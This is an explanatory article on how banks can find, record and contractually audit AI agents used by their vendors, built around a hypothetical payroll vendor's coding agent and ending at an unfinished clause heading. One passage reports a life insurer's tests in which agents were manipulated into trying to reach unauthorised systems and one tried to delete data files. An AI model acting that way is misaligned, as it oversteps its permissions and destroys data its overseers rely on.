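# Customer Rights to Audit AI Systems in Their Vendors' Operations

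## What customers need to know about AI agents at their vendors

Customer rights to audit AI systems are the legal and contractual powers that let a company inspect how its suppliers use artificial intelligence. The practice of inspecting suppliers is older than AI. Banks and insurers have outsourced payroll, data hosting and claims handling for decades, and their regulators expect them to check on these suppliers. The suppliers have begun to hand part of the work to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as changing code or records, rather than only producing text. Customers often do not know about this change, because a service contract usually specifies what the supplier delivers and leaves the method to the supplier.

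Most of the rules and experience come from finance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published 12 nonbinding recommended practices for AI in financial firms on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB revised its June consultation draft to take more account of agentic AI and third parties (outside suppliers). Banking regulators in the US and Europe are also scrutinizing AI agents, as Ofonagoro reported in *Banks Are Embracing AI* (2026).

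### A bank and its payroll vendor

In a hypothetical example, a European bank with 4,000 employees pays another company to run its payroll. That company is the vendor, which supplies a service the bank's operations depend on. The bank is the customer, which buys the service and is accountable for the result to its clients, its regulators and, in this case, its staff.

The vendor's engineers maintain the software that calculates tax and pension deductions, and since the spring they have left much of this work to a coding agent. An engineer describes a change in a sentence or two. The agent reads the existing code, edits it, runs the tests and, if the vendor classes the change as minor, puts the new version into live use without further approval. The vendor rents the agent from a software company, which runs it on an AI model that a third company develops and hosts. Both companies are subcontractors,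 meaning companies that the vendor itself relies on, and the one that develops the model is more specifically called the model provider. The bank has a contract only with the vendor, and no one at the bank knows that the agent exists.

Definitions of an agent vary, and the choice of definition affects which tools a vendor will admit are agents. The June draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines agentic AI as systems that perform complex, extended tasks autonomously, often with limited human oversight. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) likewise looks for autonomous planning over several steps. A payroll vendor could argue in good faith that its coding tool meets neither definition, since an engineer starts every job and approves the larger ones. The bank cares more that the tool can alter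 the program that calculates pay, so the simpler test of whether a tool takes actions suits a customer better. That test still excludes an assistant that only suggests code for an engineer to paste in, though its mistakes can also reach the payslip.

One large international insurer in the FSB's case studies used an AI tool to write six million lines of code in 2025, and about 80% of its developers had adopted it. Software companies have at least as much reason to use such tools.

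### Where the AI sits

AI can reach the bank's payroll from three places. One is the product the vendor sells. For example, the vendor might add an assistant that answers employees' questions about their payslips and corrects their account details on request. The bank's staff will use it, and the vendor will probably advertise it. Mayer Brown advises customers who buy such products to specify in the contract what the agent may do alone and when it must stop and ask a person. An agent might, for instance, be allowed to offer a service visit but not a refund.

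A vendor may also use AI in its own operations. Examples include the coding agent and agents that answer support tickets, reset passwords, or administer the databases that hold the bank's salary records. The product looks the same before and after the vendor adopts these agents.

The AI may also be at a vendor's subcontractor. The data centre that hosts the payroll system may use agents to manage its servers, and the model provider may replace the model under the coding agent overnight. The FSB warns that providers sometimes change underlying models without adequate notice, leaving financial firms unaware of changes that affect their risks. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, reviewed a group of large firms in late 2025 and wrote to its whole industry in April 2026. It expects firms to map the full AI supply chain,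 including their vendors' own suppliers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA calls for a step change in AI related risk management and governance* (2026).

The vendor's own operations are the hardest of these places for a customer to see into. A customer can watch a product, and some of the banks in the FSB's case studies check vendors' release notes for AI features the banks have not approved. Subcontractors leave at least a partial paper trail. European data protection law, for example, requires a vendor that handles personal data to get the customer's authorisation before passing the data to another company. A vendor does not need that authorisation to use a coding agent that reads only source code, and the agent does not appear in release notes because the vendor does not consider it a release.

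Guidance written for AI suppliers also tends to miss vendors' own use of AI agents. The FSB lists three ways banks take on outside AI: with customisation, without customisation, and embedded in a wider product. In all three, the bank receives the AI. Only a footnote in the June draft deals with vendors whose service is not AI, and it suggests that a bank may monitor whether they are building AI into that service. A payroll company that writes its code with an agent has arguably built no AI into its service. A bank that sorts its vendors into AI suppliers and others will put the payroll company in the second group and send it no AI questions.

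Disclosure documents have the same limit. In some jurisdictions, developers must publish facts about their models, including intended uses, limitations and security, or give them to the organisations that deploy the models. In the payroll case, the vendor deploys the agent. Even if the bank obtained the documents, they would describe the model in general, not the permissions that the vendor's engineers gave the agent last spring.

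The vendor's management may not know either. The FSB uses the term "shadow AI" for tools that employees adopt without authorisation, and although its concern is banks' own employees, a payroll company could have the same problem. Agents can also be hard to tell from people in a vendor's records if they work through an engineer's account. Clayton Utz's *APRA's AI letter* reports that APRA found identity and access management, the controls over who may log in to what, had not adjusted to non-human actors. That finding concerns large regulated firms, which probably have stronger controls than the average payroll company. Insurance Business' *APRA pushes insurers to narrow AI risk oversight gap* reports that the review also found firms can often see little of how models are trained, updated or constrained when the AI is built into software platforms or developer tools.

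A bank does not need to approve every tool its vendors use, but it needs to know enough about their AI agents to judge whether the vendors' checks still fit the work. If a vendor tests and reviews every change to the same standard, it should not matter whether an engineer or an agent wrote it, which fits the regulators' stated preference for rules that treat all technologies alike. However, review built around the pace of human engineers may not keep up with an agent, and the FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. Outsiders can also steer agents in ways that do not work on staff. DIGIT describes a life insurer in the FSB's final report that found, in testing, that its agents could be manipulated into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one tried to delete data files. If many of the bank's vendors rely on the same model,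 one fault in it may also reach all of them in the same week, which individual engineers' errors do not do.

### Why the bank still answers for the work

Suppose a vendor's payroll software deducts too much for pensions from the pay of 600 bank employees. They complain to the bank, because it employs them and most could not name the vendor. If the error had affected clients' accounts, the clients would also have gone to the bank, and so would the public authority that supervises it. That authority licenses the bank but may have no power over the vendor.

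The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025, explicitly keeps them fully responsible for their legal obligations when they use technology vendors. The US banking agencies took the same position in their 2023 joint guidance on third-party relationships. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) applies the principle to AI, holding that a financial firm remains accountable for what an AI system does even if another company built it. The principle matters for incentives as much as fairness. If firms could transfer this responsibility by contract, they would benefit most from outsourcing whatever was most likely to go wrong, and their clients could only bring claims against a company they never chose.

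The bank may shift some of the costs to the vendor by negotiating an indemnity, a promise by the vendor to cover certain losses. But Mayer Brown observes that indemnities in standard software contracts are often narrow, in some cases covering only outsiders' intellectual property claims, and that many contracts for AI products supply the service "as is". On terms like these, the bank pays its 600 employees and recovers little from the vendor. Panda and Basu (2026) tell bank executives in *Full recourse* that accountability for AI never leaves the bank's balance sheet.

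The rule assumes that customers can get the information they need from their vendors. *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* (McKenzie, 2026) argues that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems that they did not design and have no real insight into, so they must ask their vendors harder questions. Executives at small US banks, who rely on vendors to keep up with AI, told Ni (2026), in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*, that regulators must also set standards to account for the added risk. Their request is reasonable because a vendor with thousands of customers can ignore hard questions from one of them. Some jurisdictions already oversee the most important vendors directly, but the vendors' customers remain responsible too.

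The FSB advises firms that cannot get enough information about an AI system to test it more before use, limit it to low-risk tasks, have people monitor it more closely, or decline to buy it. These measures suit AI that the bank operates itself, but the bank cannot directly supervise the vendor's coding agent. It can recalculate a sample of payslips before each payday, which catches some errors but does not explain what caused them.

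### Four questions

To carry its responsibility, the bank needs answers to four questions about the payroll vendor:

1. Does the vendor use an agent in work that affects the bank?
2. What can the agent touch?
3. What did it do?
4. What part did it play in a failure?

A vendor's truthful answer about whether it uses AI agents can be out of date the next day, because engineers can adopt a new tool in an afternoon. A questionnaire from last year's contract renewal will not show tools adopted since then.

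An agent can touch any systems and data that its permissions allow, which may be far more than its task requires. The payroll vendor may have told its agent to work only on the deductions code, but if the agent runs under a senior engineer's account, it may also be able to read every salary at the bank. Instructions are a weak guide here, as the life insurer's tests showed. The FSB recommends giving agents the minimum access their tasks need, and a customer can check this against a list of permissions without understanding how the model works.

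Customers can find out what an agent did only if the vendor kept records at the time. Mayer Brown suggests that vendors log every decision their agents make, in a structured and readable form, and that customers have the right to audit the logs. Its proposal covers agents that a customer buys as a service. It is harder to apply to the vendor's internal tools, because a coding agent's log will mix different customers' work.

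Determining what part an agent played in a failure takes judgement as well as records. Suppose an agent at a bank's vendor changed a rounding rule, an engineer approved the change after a glance, and the test that should have caught it was two years out of date. The vendor could blame the agent, the engineer or the test. It could also tell the bank that "a software change" was responsible, which would be true but would not help the bank. Vendors and outsiders can disagree sharply about the cause, as they did over the role of AI coding tools in outages at Amazon.

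The FSB's principle of proportionality applies to all four. Nobody expects a bank to pursue them with a low-risk vendor such as an office plant service. For all but a handful of vendors, a small bank may reasonably ask only whether an agent exists and what it can access.

### The means of getting answers

An audit right is a contractual or legal power to inspect a vendor's records, systems, premises and staff. Of the customer's usual tools, only this one can, in principle, answer all four questions. Using it costs money and uses up goodwill with the vendor, and the customer has to know what to ask for.

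An outsourcing register is a structured list of a company's contracts with vendors. Regulated firms, such as banks, must keep one and often file it with their supervisor. The register shows which vendors a bank depends on, but it only includes information about AI that the bank has found out and recorded.

In a pooled audit, several customers of the same vendor commission one audit and share the cost and the findings. The FSB mentions pooled audits and independent auditors as options for overseeing AI suppliers. Pooled audits give small banks some of the bargaining power that each lacks alone.

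An assurance report is a report or certificate on a vendor's controls, issued by an auditor the vendor pays. Examples are SOC 2, a common report on security controls, and certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Mayer Brown notes that a standard software contract may limit the customer's audit rights to receiving a SOC report that the vendor gives all its customers.

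The law gives customers a right to inspect vendors in two main areas, finance and personal data. In finance, DORA requires EU firms to secure audit rights over technology vendors that support their critical or important functions, but the bank may well not classify payroll as one of these. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to every industry and requires a vendor that processes personal data for a customer to let the customer audit it. Payroll consists of personal data, so the bank has this right. However, the right concerns how the vendor handles the data, and it probably does not extend to an agent that miscalculates a pension without misusing anyone's information.

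Elsewhere, a customer such as a furniture maker whose stock-control vendor runs on agents can inspect only what its contract allows. Supervisors' guidance pushes regulated firms to ask for more, but vendors can refuse. MinterEllison's *APRA's AI letter* warns Australian firms that many standard vendor terms will not meet APRA's expectations, which include inspection rights and notice of model updates. The two European laws don't mention AI agents or expressly require a vendor to announce that its engineers have started using one, so the bank could hold an audit right over its payroll vendor for years without thinking to ask about the coding agent.

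## Finding and recording vendors' AI use

The easiest way for the bank to learn about the payroll vendor's coding agent is to ask. Most large customers already send their vendors security questionnaires before signing and about once a year afterwards, so a few more questions add little work. The bank can partly check the answers against two documents that vendors commonly publish, the list of companies that handle personal data for the vendor and the release notes for its product. The bank then records what it has learned in its outsourcing register. EU law prescribes the register's layout, including its individual columns.

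### Questionnaires

A questionnaire can cover the vendor's own operations, which public documents seldom describe, but the wording matters. If the bank asks whether the payroll service uses AI, the vendor can truthfully answer no, because the agent only writes the software. It is better to ask about the behaviour that worries the bank, such as whether any tool can change code, settings or customer records without a person approving each change. The bank can also ask which systems the tool can write to and whose model it runs on. The vendor can answer these questions without first deciding whether its tool is an agent.

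Sales or compliance staff often fill in questionnaires from a library of approved replies, and they may not know what the payroll engineers installed in April. The bank can ask the head of engineering to sign the answers, and can request a document that the vendor keeps for its own purposes, such as the list of accounts that may put code into live use. An invoice for the coding tool also helps, since a vendor that pays for 60 licences cannot plausibly describe its use as a small trial. Free tools leave no invoice, so an employee's unauthorised experiment with one will probably go unreported in the questionnaire.

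Most of the work comes from the number of questionnaires. A bank with 800 vendors can write five questions in an afternoon but needs weeks to read the replies. A vendor with thousands of customers receives a differently worded version from each, so it tends to send everyone the same page of reassurance. The long questionnaire is worth the trouble mainly for vendors whose software calculates or changes something the bank is responsible for. Even a careful reply is only the vendor's word, but a dated written statement is useful if the vendor later blames a failure on a tool it had said it did not have.

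### Subprocessor lists and release notes

A "subprocessor" is a company that handles personal data on a vendor's behalf. The General Data Protection Regulation lets a customer authorise subprocessors in general terms, but the vendor must then announce additions and replacements in advance and give the customer a chance to object. Many vendors do this with a public web page and an email alert. If the payroll vendor's new payslip assistant sends employees' questions to a model provider, that provider should appear on the page before the first question is sent. Vendors have no similar legal duty to keep the questionnaire or the release notes current.

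Subprocessor lists have gaps even where personal data is involved. A vendor may reach a model through a cloud company that already hosts its systems. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, so a list that already includes Microsoft may need no new name when the vendor starts sending data to a model. A vendor that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has no new subprocessor to declare. The lists typically give a company's name, location and purpose, but not whether an agent can change records or only read them.

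The bank can still use the list to raise questions. If the coding agent's account can open the salary database as well as the source code, employees' data may pass to the model provider, which would then belong on the list. The bank can ask the vendor why the provider is missing, and the vendor has to check what the agent's account can read before answering.

Release notes show AI in the product, such as the payslip assistant, and sometimes features that the vendor has switched on by default. They usually arrive on the day of the change or after it, and a vendor may describe an AI feature as "smart matching" or simply as an improvement. They give at most a hint of AI use in the vendor's own operations. If minor releases of the payroll software go from one a month to several a week, the vendor has probably changed how it writes code, and the bank has a reason to send the engineering questions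 again. A vendor's job advertisements, or a toolmaker's website that names the vendor as a customer, can also give the bank a reason to ask again.

### Undisclosed use at Deloitte

Undisclosed AI use has sometimes become known only because someone outside the contract noticed errors. In the best-documented case, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000) to review the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report, which the department published in July 2025, contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic papers that do not exist (Newsday, 2025). Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors, and the Australian Financial Review reported them in August, according to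 the trade site SightsIn Plus.

The department published a corrected version on 3 October, though a note in it, quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), dates the update to 26 September. The new version disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used a generative AI model through Azure OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Deloitte maintained the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, but agreed to refund part of the fee. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department in a letter of 14 October. That November, Fortune reported a second case, in which a million-dollar Deloitte report for a Canadian government contained fabricated research.

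Deloitte's tool only produced text, so it was not an agent, but the customer had the same difficulty. The original report was dated 4 July, and the disclosure came nearly three months later. Rudge could find the errors because the report was public and a reader can look up a court judgment. Nobody outside the payroll vendor can read its source code, and an agent that rounds pension contributions the wrong way leaves no false footnote to find. The known cases are weak evidence of how common undisclosed use is, because they come from work that outsiders could check and that contained mistakes. A vendor whose AI works well may never have to mention it.

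### What the DORA register records

The register that DORA requires covers contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the register's 15 tables. Four keys link them: the contract's reference number, the codes that identify the financial firm and the vendor, an identifier for the business function that the service supports, and the type of service. A supervisor can use these keys to trace every function at every firm that depends on a given vendor.

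The bank first has to decide whether a service belongs in the register. *Managing of ICT third-party risk*, guidance from Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA, uses a broad definition that includes digital and data services a vendor provides through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. Payroll software that the bank uses online clearly qualifies, but a debt collector whose staff use an AI agent for their letters may not. Consulting counts only if the contract has a clear link to ICT systems, so a bank that bought a policy report like Deloitte's would probably have no entry for it.

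For each contract, the bank records a reference number, the type of agreement (standalone, master or subsidiary), the annual cost, the start and end dates, and the country where the vendor processes data. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank must also record the notice periods, the governing law, the country from which the vendor provides the service, whether the vendor stores data, and how sensitive that data is (low, medium or high). These extra items are optional for the payroll contract if the bank regards payroll as non-critical, so the register need not show that the vendor's systems hold 4,000 salaries.

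The bank records the type of service using a code from S01 to S19. The codes include software development (S02), data analysis (S06), computing power (S08), running and maintaining systems (S14) and three kinds of cloud service (S17 to S19). There is no code for AI, so a bank that buys access to a language model directly would have to file it under a cloud service or data analysis, among contracts unrelated to AI. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which collects the registers for the EU, has confirmed that firms should use the same codes when they report the categories of their vendors, so AI is not identified separately in that report either.

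The omission fits the way European supervisors read the law. Germany's BaFin issued guidance in December 2025 that treats AI systems as one kind of network and information system, according to PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector*. The guidance leaves aside questions of model logic and autonomy. This approach usefully applies every existing DORA duty to AI without new legislation, but it also means that nobody filling in the register has to ask whether a service involves AI.

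In the register, the bank names the business function, links it to a licensed activity or to "support functions", and states whether it is critical or important. The bank may answer "assessment not performed". It then enters the date of the criticality assessment, how many hours of downtime and of data loss the function can tolerate, and the impact of discontinuing it. These fields cover what happens if a service stops. An AI agent's mistake in the deductions code would more likely leave the payroll running on time with the wrong amounts, and the register has no field for that impact.

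Each company in the subcontracting chain has a rank. The direct vendor is 1, its subcontractor is 2, and the subcontractor's own supplier is 3. Each row also names the company that receives the subcontracted service. The bank records subcontractors only if the service supports a critical or important function, unless the direct vendor belongs to the bank's own group. In that case, the bank must record at least the first subcontractor outside the group, whatever the function.

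Reclassifying payroll as critical would probably not bring the coding agent into the chain. The rule covers subcontractors whose disruption would impair the security or continuity of the service. If the coding tool went offline for a week, the vendor's engineers would write code by hand and employees would still be paid on time, so the vendor could reasonably leave out both the software company and the model provider. An agent that runs the servers or resets passwords is more likely to be covered. The test is whether the service could survive without the subcontractor, but the bank's worry is often that an AI supplier will keep working and do something wrong.

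The assessment covers only critical services. The bank records how easily it could replace the vendor, whether it has an exit plan, and the date of the last audit. That date must come from an audit by the bank's own staff, an auditor it appoints or a group of customers, not from a vendor's certificate. If nobody has audited the vendor, the bank enters 31 December 9999. This field shows supervisors whether a bank has ever used its audit right, but the register does not record what the audit examined.

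In a December 2024 consultation, the UK regulators proposed a narrower register that would cover only material arrangements, including third-party services other than outsourcing. The payroll vendor would probably have fallen outside it, while the DORA register includes even minor ICT contracts.

### The payroll vendor's entry

With the standard fields, the bank's entry for the payroll vendor might read as follows.

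| Standard field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contract | HR-2023-014, standalone, €310,000 a year |
| Dates | 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2027 |
| Vendor | Payroll company, with its legal entity identifier |
| Type of service | S19, software as a service |
| Country of data processing | Ireland |
| Licensed activity and function | Support functions; payroll |
| Critical or important | No |
| Tolerable downtime | 72 hours |
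| Tolerable data loss | 24 hours |
| Impact of discontinuing | Medium |
| Supply chain | Rank 1: payroll company |

Every line is correct, but the entry would have looked the same before the vendor adopted the coding agent. The regulation does let firms add their own information, in any format, where it helps them manage risk or contracts. Six extra fields would cover most of what the bank needs.

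| Added field | Entry | Where the vendor can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Coding agent, rented from a software company | Licence or invoice |
| Purpose | Edits the code that calculates tax and pension deductions | Head of engineering |
| Permissions | Edits payroll source code; puts minor changes into live use; its account can also read the salary database | Access list for the account |
| Model provider | Name of the company, with the model's name and version | Settings of the coding tool |
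| Human approval | An engineer approves major changes; nobody approves minor ones | Release rules |
| Date of last change | 14 April 2026, when the vendor let the agent release minor changes | Change log |

The permissions line is the most useful because it exposes access that the task does not need. The approval line should lead the bank to ask who decides that a change to a pension formula is minor. If a vendor cannot fill in the third column, that is also useful to the bank, because a company that does not know which model its tool runs on is unlikely to notice when the model changes.

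The bank would do well to also record when the vendor last confirmed the entry and who confirmed it. Without the date, a reader cannot tell whether an agent has stayed the same since April or nobody has asked about it since then. The bank also needs a separate row for each agent, and should keep these fields in its own table, linked to the official register by contract number. The Austrian supervisor rejects files that fail its validation rules, so adding columns to the official template could get the bank's filing rejected.

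Filling in the row takes perhaps an hour of the vendor's time and an hour of the bank's, if both know whom to ask. Keeping it current takes longer. A large bank might sensibly keep such rows for 30 or 40 vendors and record only "agent: yes, no or unknown" for the rest. "Unknown" should be an accepted answer because staff who must choose between yes and no will tend to choose no.

### How accurate the registers are

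The *DORA-update 7* (2026) from the AFM, the Dutch financial markets authority, reports that the EBA accepted 40% of the DORA registers from AFM-supervised Dutch firms in 2025, the first year of filing, and 94% in 2026. In 2025, firms could submit a spreadsheet, and the AFM converted it into the required data format. In 2026, they had to supply that format themselves, but an automated system returned the EBA's feedback and let them resubmit as often as they liked. Many firms also hired outside companies to convert the files and help complete the register.

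Part of the rise therefore reflects practice, paid help and unlimited attempts. Acceptance also doesn't guarantee that a register's entries are accurate. The Central Bank of Ireland told firms in *Reporting Registers of Information* to expect an extra round of EBA checks in April 2026. Its examples of entries that would fail included a vendor named "not applicable" and a vendor whose parent company had the identification code 9999999DUMMY99999999. Firms had presumably been making such entries. Sweden's supervisor, Finansinspektionen, confirms in *DORA Additional Data Quality Feedback* (2026) that flaws in the previous year's data prompted the new round.

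The Swedish document lists 23 of these extra checks, which cover the names and identification codes of vendors and their parent companies, the country of a vendor's headquarters, and the size of the reporting firm's assets. None tests whether a firm chose the right service code, judged a function's importance sensibly or listed every subcontractor it should have, so the payroll entry above would pass. Errors like these are harder for a supervisor to catch, because it would have to know the firm's contracts.

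The priorities make sense because EU supervisors use the registers to find the vendors on which the whole financial system depends. They have designated 19 critical providers so far. To count how many banks rely on one cloud company, supervisors need every bank to identify that company in the same way, but they do not need to know how it writes its software.

Firms have found even this much difficult. AFME, which lobbies for Europe's large banks, complained that national authorities handled the first filing in different ways, and it wants a single EU system for the registers. In Luxembourg, only about 40% of the firms that had to file had done so by 16 March 2026, two weeks before the deadline, according to EY's *DORA Register of Information* (2026). EY's explanation is that many firms had never before combined records from their purchasing, legal, IT and risk departments. This is plausible,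 though EY sells help with the registers and so has an interest in stressing the difficulty. A firm that struggles to record its vendors' names correctly is not ready to track their AI agents, and if a bank adds AI fields to a weak register, those fields may be left blank.

### How quickly an entry goes out of date

Austrian firms sent in their 2026 annual registers between 16 February and 13 March. The data described the position on 31 December 2025, so it was up to 72 days old when it arrived. If the calendar stays the same, an AI agent that the payroll vendor adopted in April 2026 could not appear in a filing until early 2027, about ten months later, even if the template had a field for it.

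Firms must keep the register accurate between filings and give it to their supervisor on request. They must also tell the supervisor in good time about planned contracts for critical functions and about functions that become critical, according to the European Banking Authority's answer on reporting. The Dutch authority received 54 notifications of new contracts in 2025. A vendor's decision to give its engineers an AI agent triggers none of these duties, because neither the bank's contract nor the function changes.

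The added fields go out of date at different speeds. The agent's purpose may stay the same for a year. Its permissions can change in a minute, if an engineer widens its access for one job and forgets to narrow it again. The model is the least stable item, and it can change in several ways without any decision by the payroll vendor. The model provider may update a model and keep its name, or withdraw an old version on a set date and move users to its successor. The software company that sells the coding tool may switch to a cheaper provider. Some tools also let each engineer pick a model, so the correct entry at any given time may list several models from different companies.

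Suppose the vendor confirms the whole entry on 1 September, and on 9 September the model provider replaces the model. The agent's permissions and the approval rule stay the same. But the vendor tested the agent with the old model, and relied on that model's behavior when it decided that minor changes needed no approval. The new model may well be better on average, but it may also make different mistakes, including some that the vendor's tests weren't designed to catch. Five of the six fields are still correct, but the bank's reasons for accepting them are out of date.

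The bank's time is better spent recording the vendor's rule for using models than tracking version numbers. The rule might be, for example, that engineers may use only models from a named list and that the vendor repeats a set of payroll tests whenever the list changes. Such a rule stays current longer than a version number, and an auditor can later compare it with the logs. The exact version matters mainly after a failure, when the bank needs to know what was running on a particular day, and only the vendor's records can show that. The bank can use the register to see when to ask for an update, but a vendor has no reason to volunteer one unless its contract requires it.

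### Models without a contract

Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without a service contract. The payroll vendor could put one on its own servers and build a coding agent around it. It would then have no invoice, subprocessor or subcontractor to declare, and the model's developer might not know that the vendor exists.

DORA's register is designed to record contracts for services, so it has little room for this arrangement. The Austrian supervisor has addressed the closest existing case, open-source software. In its view, a firm that only takes code from a public repository and uses it internally is not receiving an ICT service, but it may be if support or advice comes with the code. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a downloaded model, although the guidance does not mention models. DORA's rules on how firms acquire,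 develop and maintain their systems may still cover the code, but they apply to the bank's own systems. The payroll vendor is not a financial firm, so it would not have to follow them for its systems.

The bank's added fields are easier to fill in for a downloaded model in one respect, because the model stays the same until the vendor replaces it. The entry should name the developer, the version and the date of the download, and state that the vendor hosts the model itself. The vendor then takes on work that a model provider would otherwise do, such as fixing security flaws and watching for misuse. The bank should ask who does this work, since it may fall to a single engineer.

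The public authorities that monitor AI across the financial system face the same gaps on a larger scale. In October 2025 the FSB told the G20 that authorities were still in the early stages of tracking AI adoption. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reported that dependence on outside suppliers was among the risks they found especially hard to monitor, because data are scarce and suppliers are opaque. Central Banking's *FSB urges tighter oversight of AI adoption in finance* adds that definitions and reporting requirements differ between authorities, so the data they do have are hard to combine.

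In announcing the report, the Financial Stability Board (2025) proposes a mix of direct indicators and proxies for AI adoption and highlights financial firms' reliance on a few critical suppliers in the AI supply chain. A European supervisor could use the DORA registers as a proxy by searching them for the main model providers' identification codes. The search would find banks that buy directly from a model provider and some that depend on one through a critical service. It would miss models that a bank reaches through its cloud company, models it downloads, and the model behind a payroll vendor's coding agent.

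## Writing audit rights into the contract

The payroll contract runs until 31 December 2027 and contains nothing about the coding agent. The bank can ask for an amendment now or wait for the renewal. Either way, European law sets some of the terms, regardless of the vendor's standard form. These mostly cover security, data and continuity, so the bank has to draft the terms on AI agents itself.

### Terms the law already requires

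DORA's contract rules are in Articles 28 to 30, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Art. 28 DORA*. Every contract for technology services must include a basic set of terms. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract needs further terms.

| Subject | Every technology contract | Added for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Full description and service levels | Precise targets that the firm can monitor |
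| Notice | Advance warning if the vendor plans to move the service or data to another place | Warning of developments that might materially affect the vendor's ability to meet the service levels |
| Incidents | Help from the vendor, free or at a price set beforehand | Tested contingency plans |
| Inspection | Full cooperation with the firm's supervisor | Unrestricted access and audit for the firm, its chosen auditor and its supervisor |
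| Ending | Termination rights and minimum notice periods | An exit strategy with a transition period |

If the bank classes payroll as non-critical, the vendor must cooperate with the bank's supervisor but can turn away the bank's own auditors.

The terms for critical functions are much stronger. Auditors may copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the vendor's operations, and the vendor's other contracts and internal policies must not obstruct them. But if an audit would affect other customers' rights, the customer and vendor can agree on a different form of assurance. A vendor is likely to use this option for a coding agent's logs, which mix several customers' work.

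Even for a critical service, the duty to give notice probably does not require a vendor to report that it has adopted a coding agent. The vendor expects the agent to help it meet its service levels, so it can sincerely conclude that it has nothing to report. The termination rules are broader. Every technology contract must let the firm leave over a significant breach, proven weaknesses in how the vendor manages technology risk, or circumstances that could alter the vendor's performance, including material changes at the vendor. An agent that rewrites the deductions code might well qualify. But the firm has to discover the change through its own monitoring, so it may have a right to leave over a change it never learns about.

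The General Data Protection Regulation is more useful than DORA for a service like payroll, but it covers only the handling of personal data. Under Article 28(3)(h), the contract must require the vendor to give the customer all the information needed to show that the vendor meets its duties under that article, and to allow inspections by the customer or an auditor the customer appoints. Because the agent's account can open the salary database, the bank can ask for the account's permissions, a record of what it opened and the names of any companies that received the data. If the vendor then removes the account's access to salaries, as it should, the bank loses most of its legal grounds for inspecting the agent's later work.

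The EU's AI Act sets duties for suppliers and users of AI, mostly for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or score credit. A company that provides such a system must agree in writing with its own suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. Organisations that use the system must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A delay would make little difference to the payroll contract, because a tool that edits source code is very unlikely to count as high-risk and the Act gives customers no right to inspect their vendors' internal tools.

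In the US, the banking agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships lists subjects for banks to consider in contract negotiations, including audits, subcontractors and termination. It does not have the force of law. Under the guidance, banks with little bargaining power should work out what risk a weak contract leaves them with, decide whether they can accept it, and consider negotiating jointly with other banks. The agencies' separate guidance on model risk, revised in April 2026, mainly concerns models a bank uses in its own decisions.

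Public buyers have come closer to asking vendors directly about their AI use, though the UK and US governments both leave the decision to the individual buyer. In 2024 the UK's Cabinet Office published optional questions for public bodies to ask bidders about the use of AI in writing the bid and in the service itself. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to consider requiring disclosure where vendors might use AI that the agency had not asked for, a situation similar to the payroll vendor's. A disclosure term in the Australian contract with Deloitte would have given the department grounds to object as soon as it learned about the AI model.

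### The Financial Stability Board's practice 12

The last of the FSB's 12 practices covers outside AI suppliers. According to DIGIT's summary of the final version of October 2026, a financial firm should manage its dependence on them with attention to performance, transparency, data quality, supply-chain concentration and business continuity. The practice is not binding, and it is too general to copy into a contract. The FSB's June draft is more detailed and recommends contract terms on monitoring, access, audit, information, continuity, data and termination. Some of the international banks in its case studies also require notice of changes and reassess their AI suppliers at set intervals.

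A contract can adopt one rule from the final guidance almost unchanged. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must get a person's approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. For the payroll vendor, a trigger might be any change to a formula that affects net pay.

Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, predicts that the practices will influence supervisors even though they are nonbinding. GFMA (2026), a trade body for large financial firms, supported the draft but did not want it to create prescriptive supervisory expectations. Banks have good reason to want flexibility in their own use of AI, but a prescriptive rule would help them negotiate with vendors, because a vendor finds it harder to refuse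 a clause that the bank's supervisor requires.

### Sample clauses

The wording below is for the payroll contract. A lawyer would have to adapt it to the governing law and the contract's existing terms.

**Definition of an AI agent**

> "AI Agent" means software that uses an AI model and can change code, settings, records or access rights, whether or not a person starts or approves its work. It includes software that the Vendor or a Subcontractor uses internally to provide or maintain the Service.

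The second sentence matters most, because without it a vendor could read the clause as covering only the product it sells. Vendors tend to complain that such a definition is too wide, and they have a point, since it would cover a tool that sorts the office's email. The bank can narrow it to software that can access the bank's data or the code and systems that produce its payslips. It should resist limiting the definition to "autonomous" systems, which would let the vendor leave out its coding tool.

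Contract terms on staff are not enough to cover a coding agent, though a vendor may also argue that they are, because an engineer is responsible for everything the agent does. These terms usually require background checks and annual training, which have no sensible equivalent for an agent. The FSB considered a similar comparison between AI and staff, but its final guidance removed a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warns that agents "do not reason like humans", The Express Tribune reported.

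**Notice of new agents and changes**

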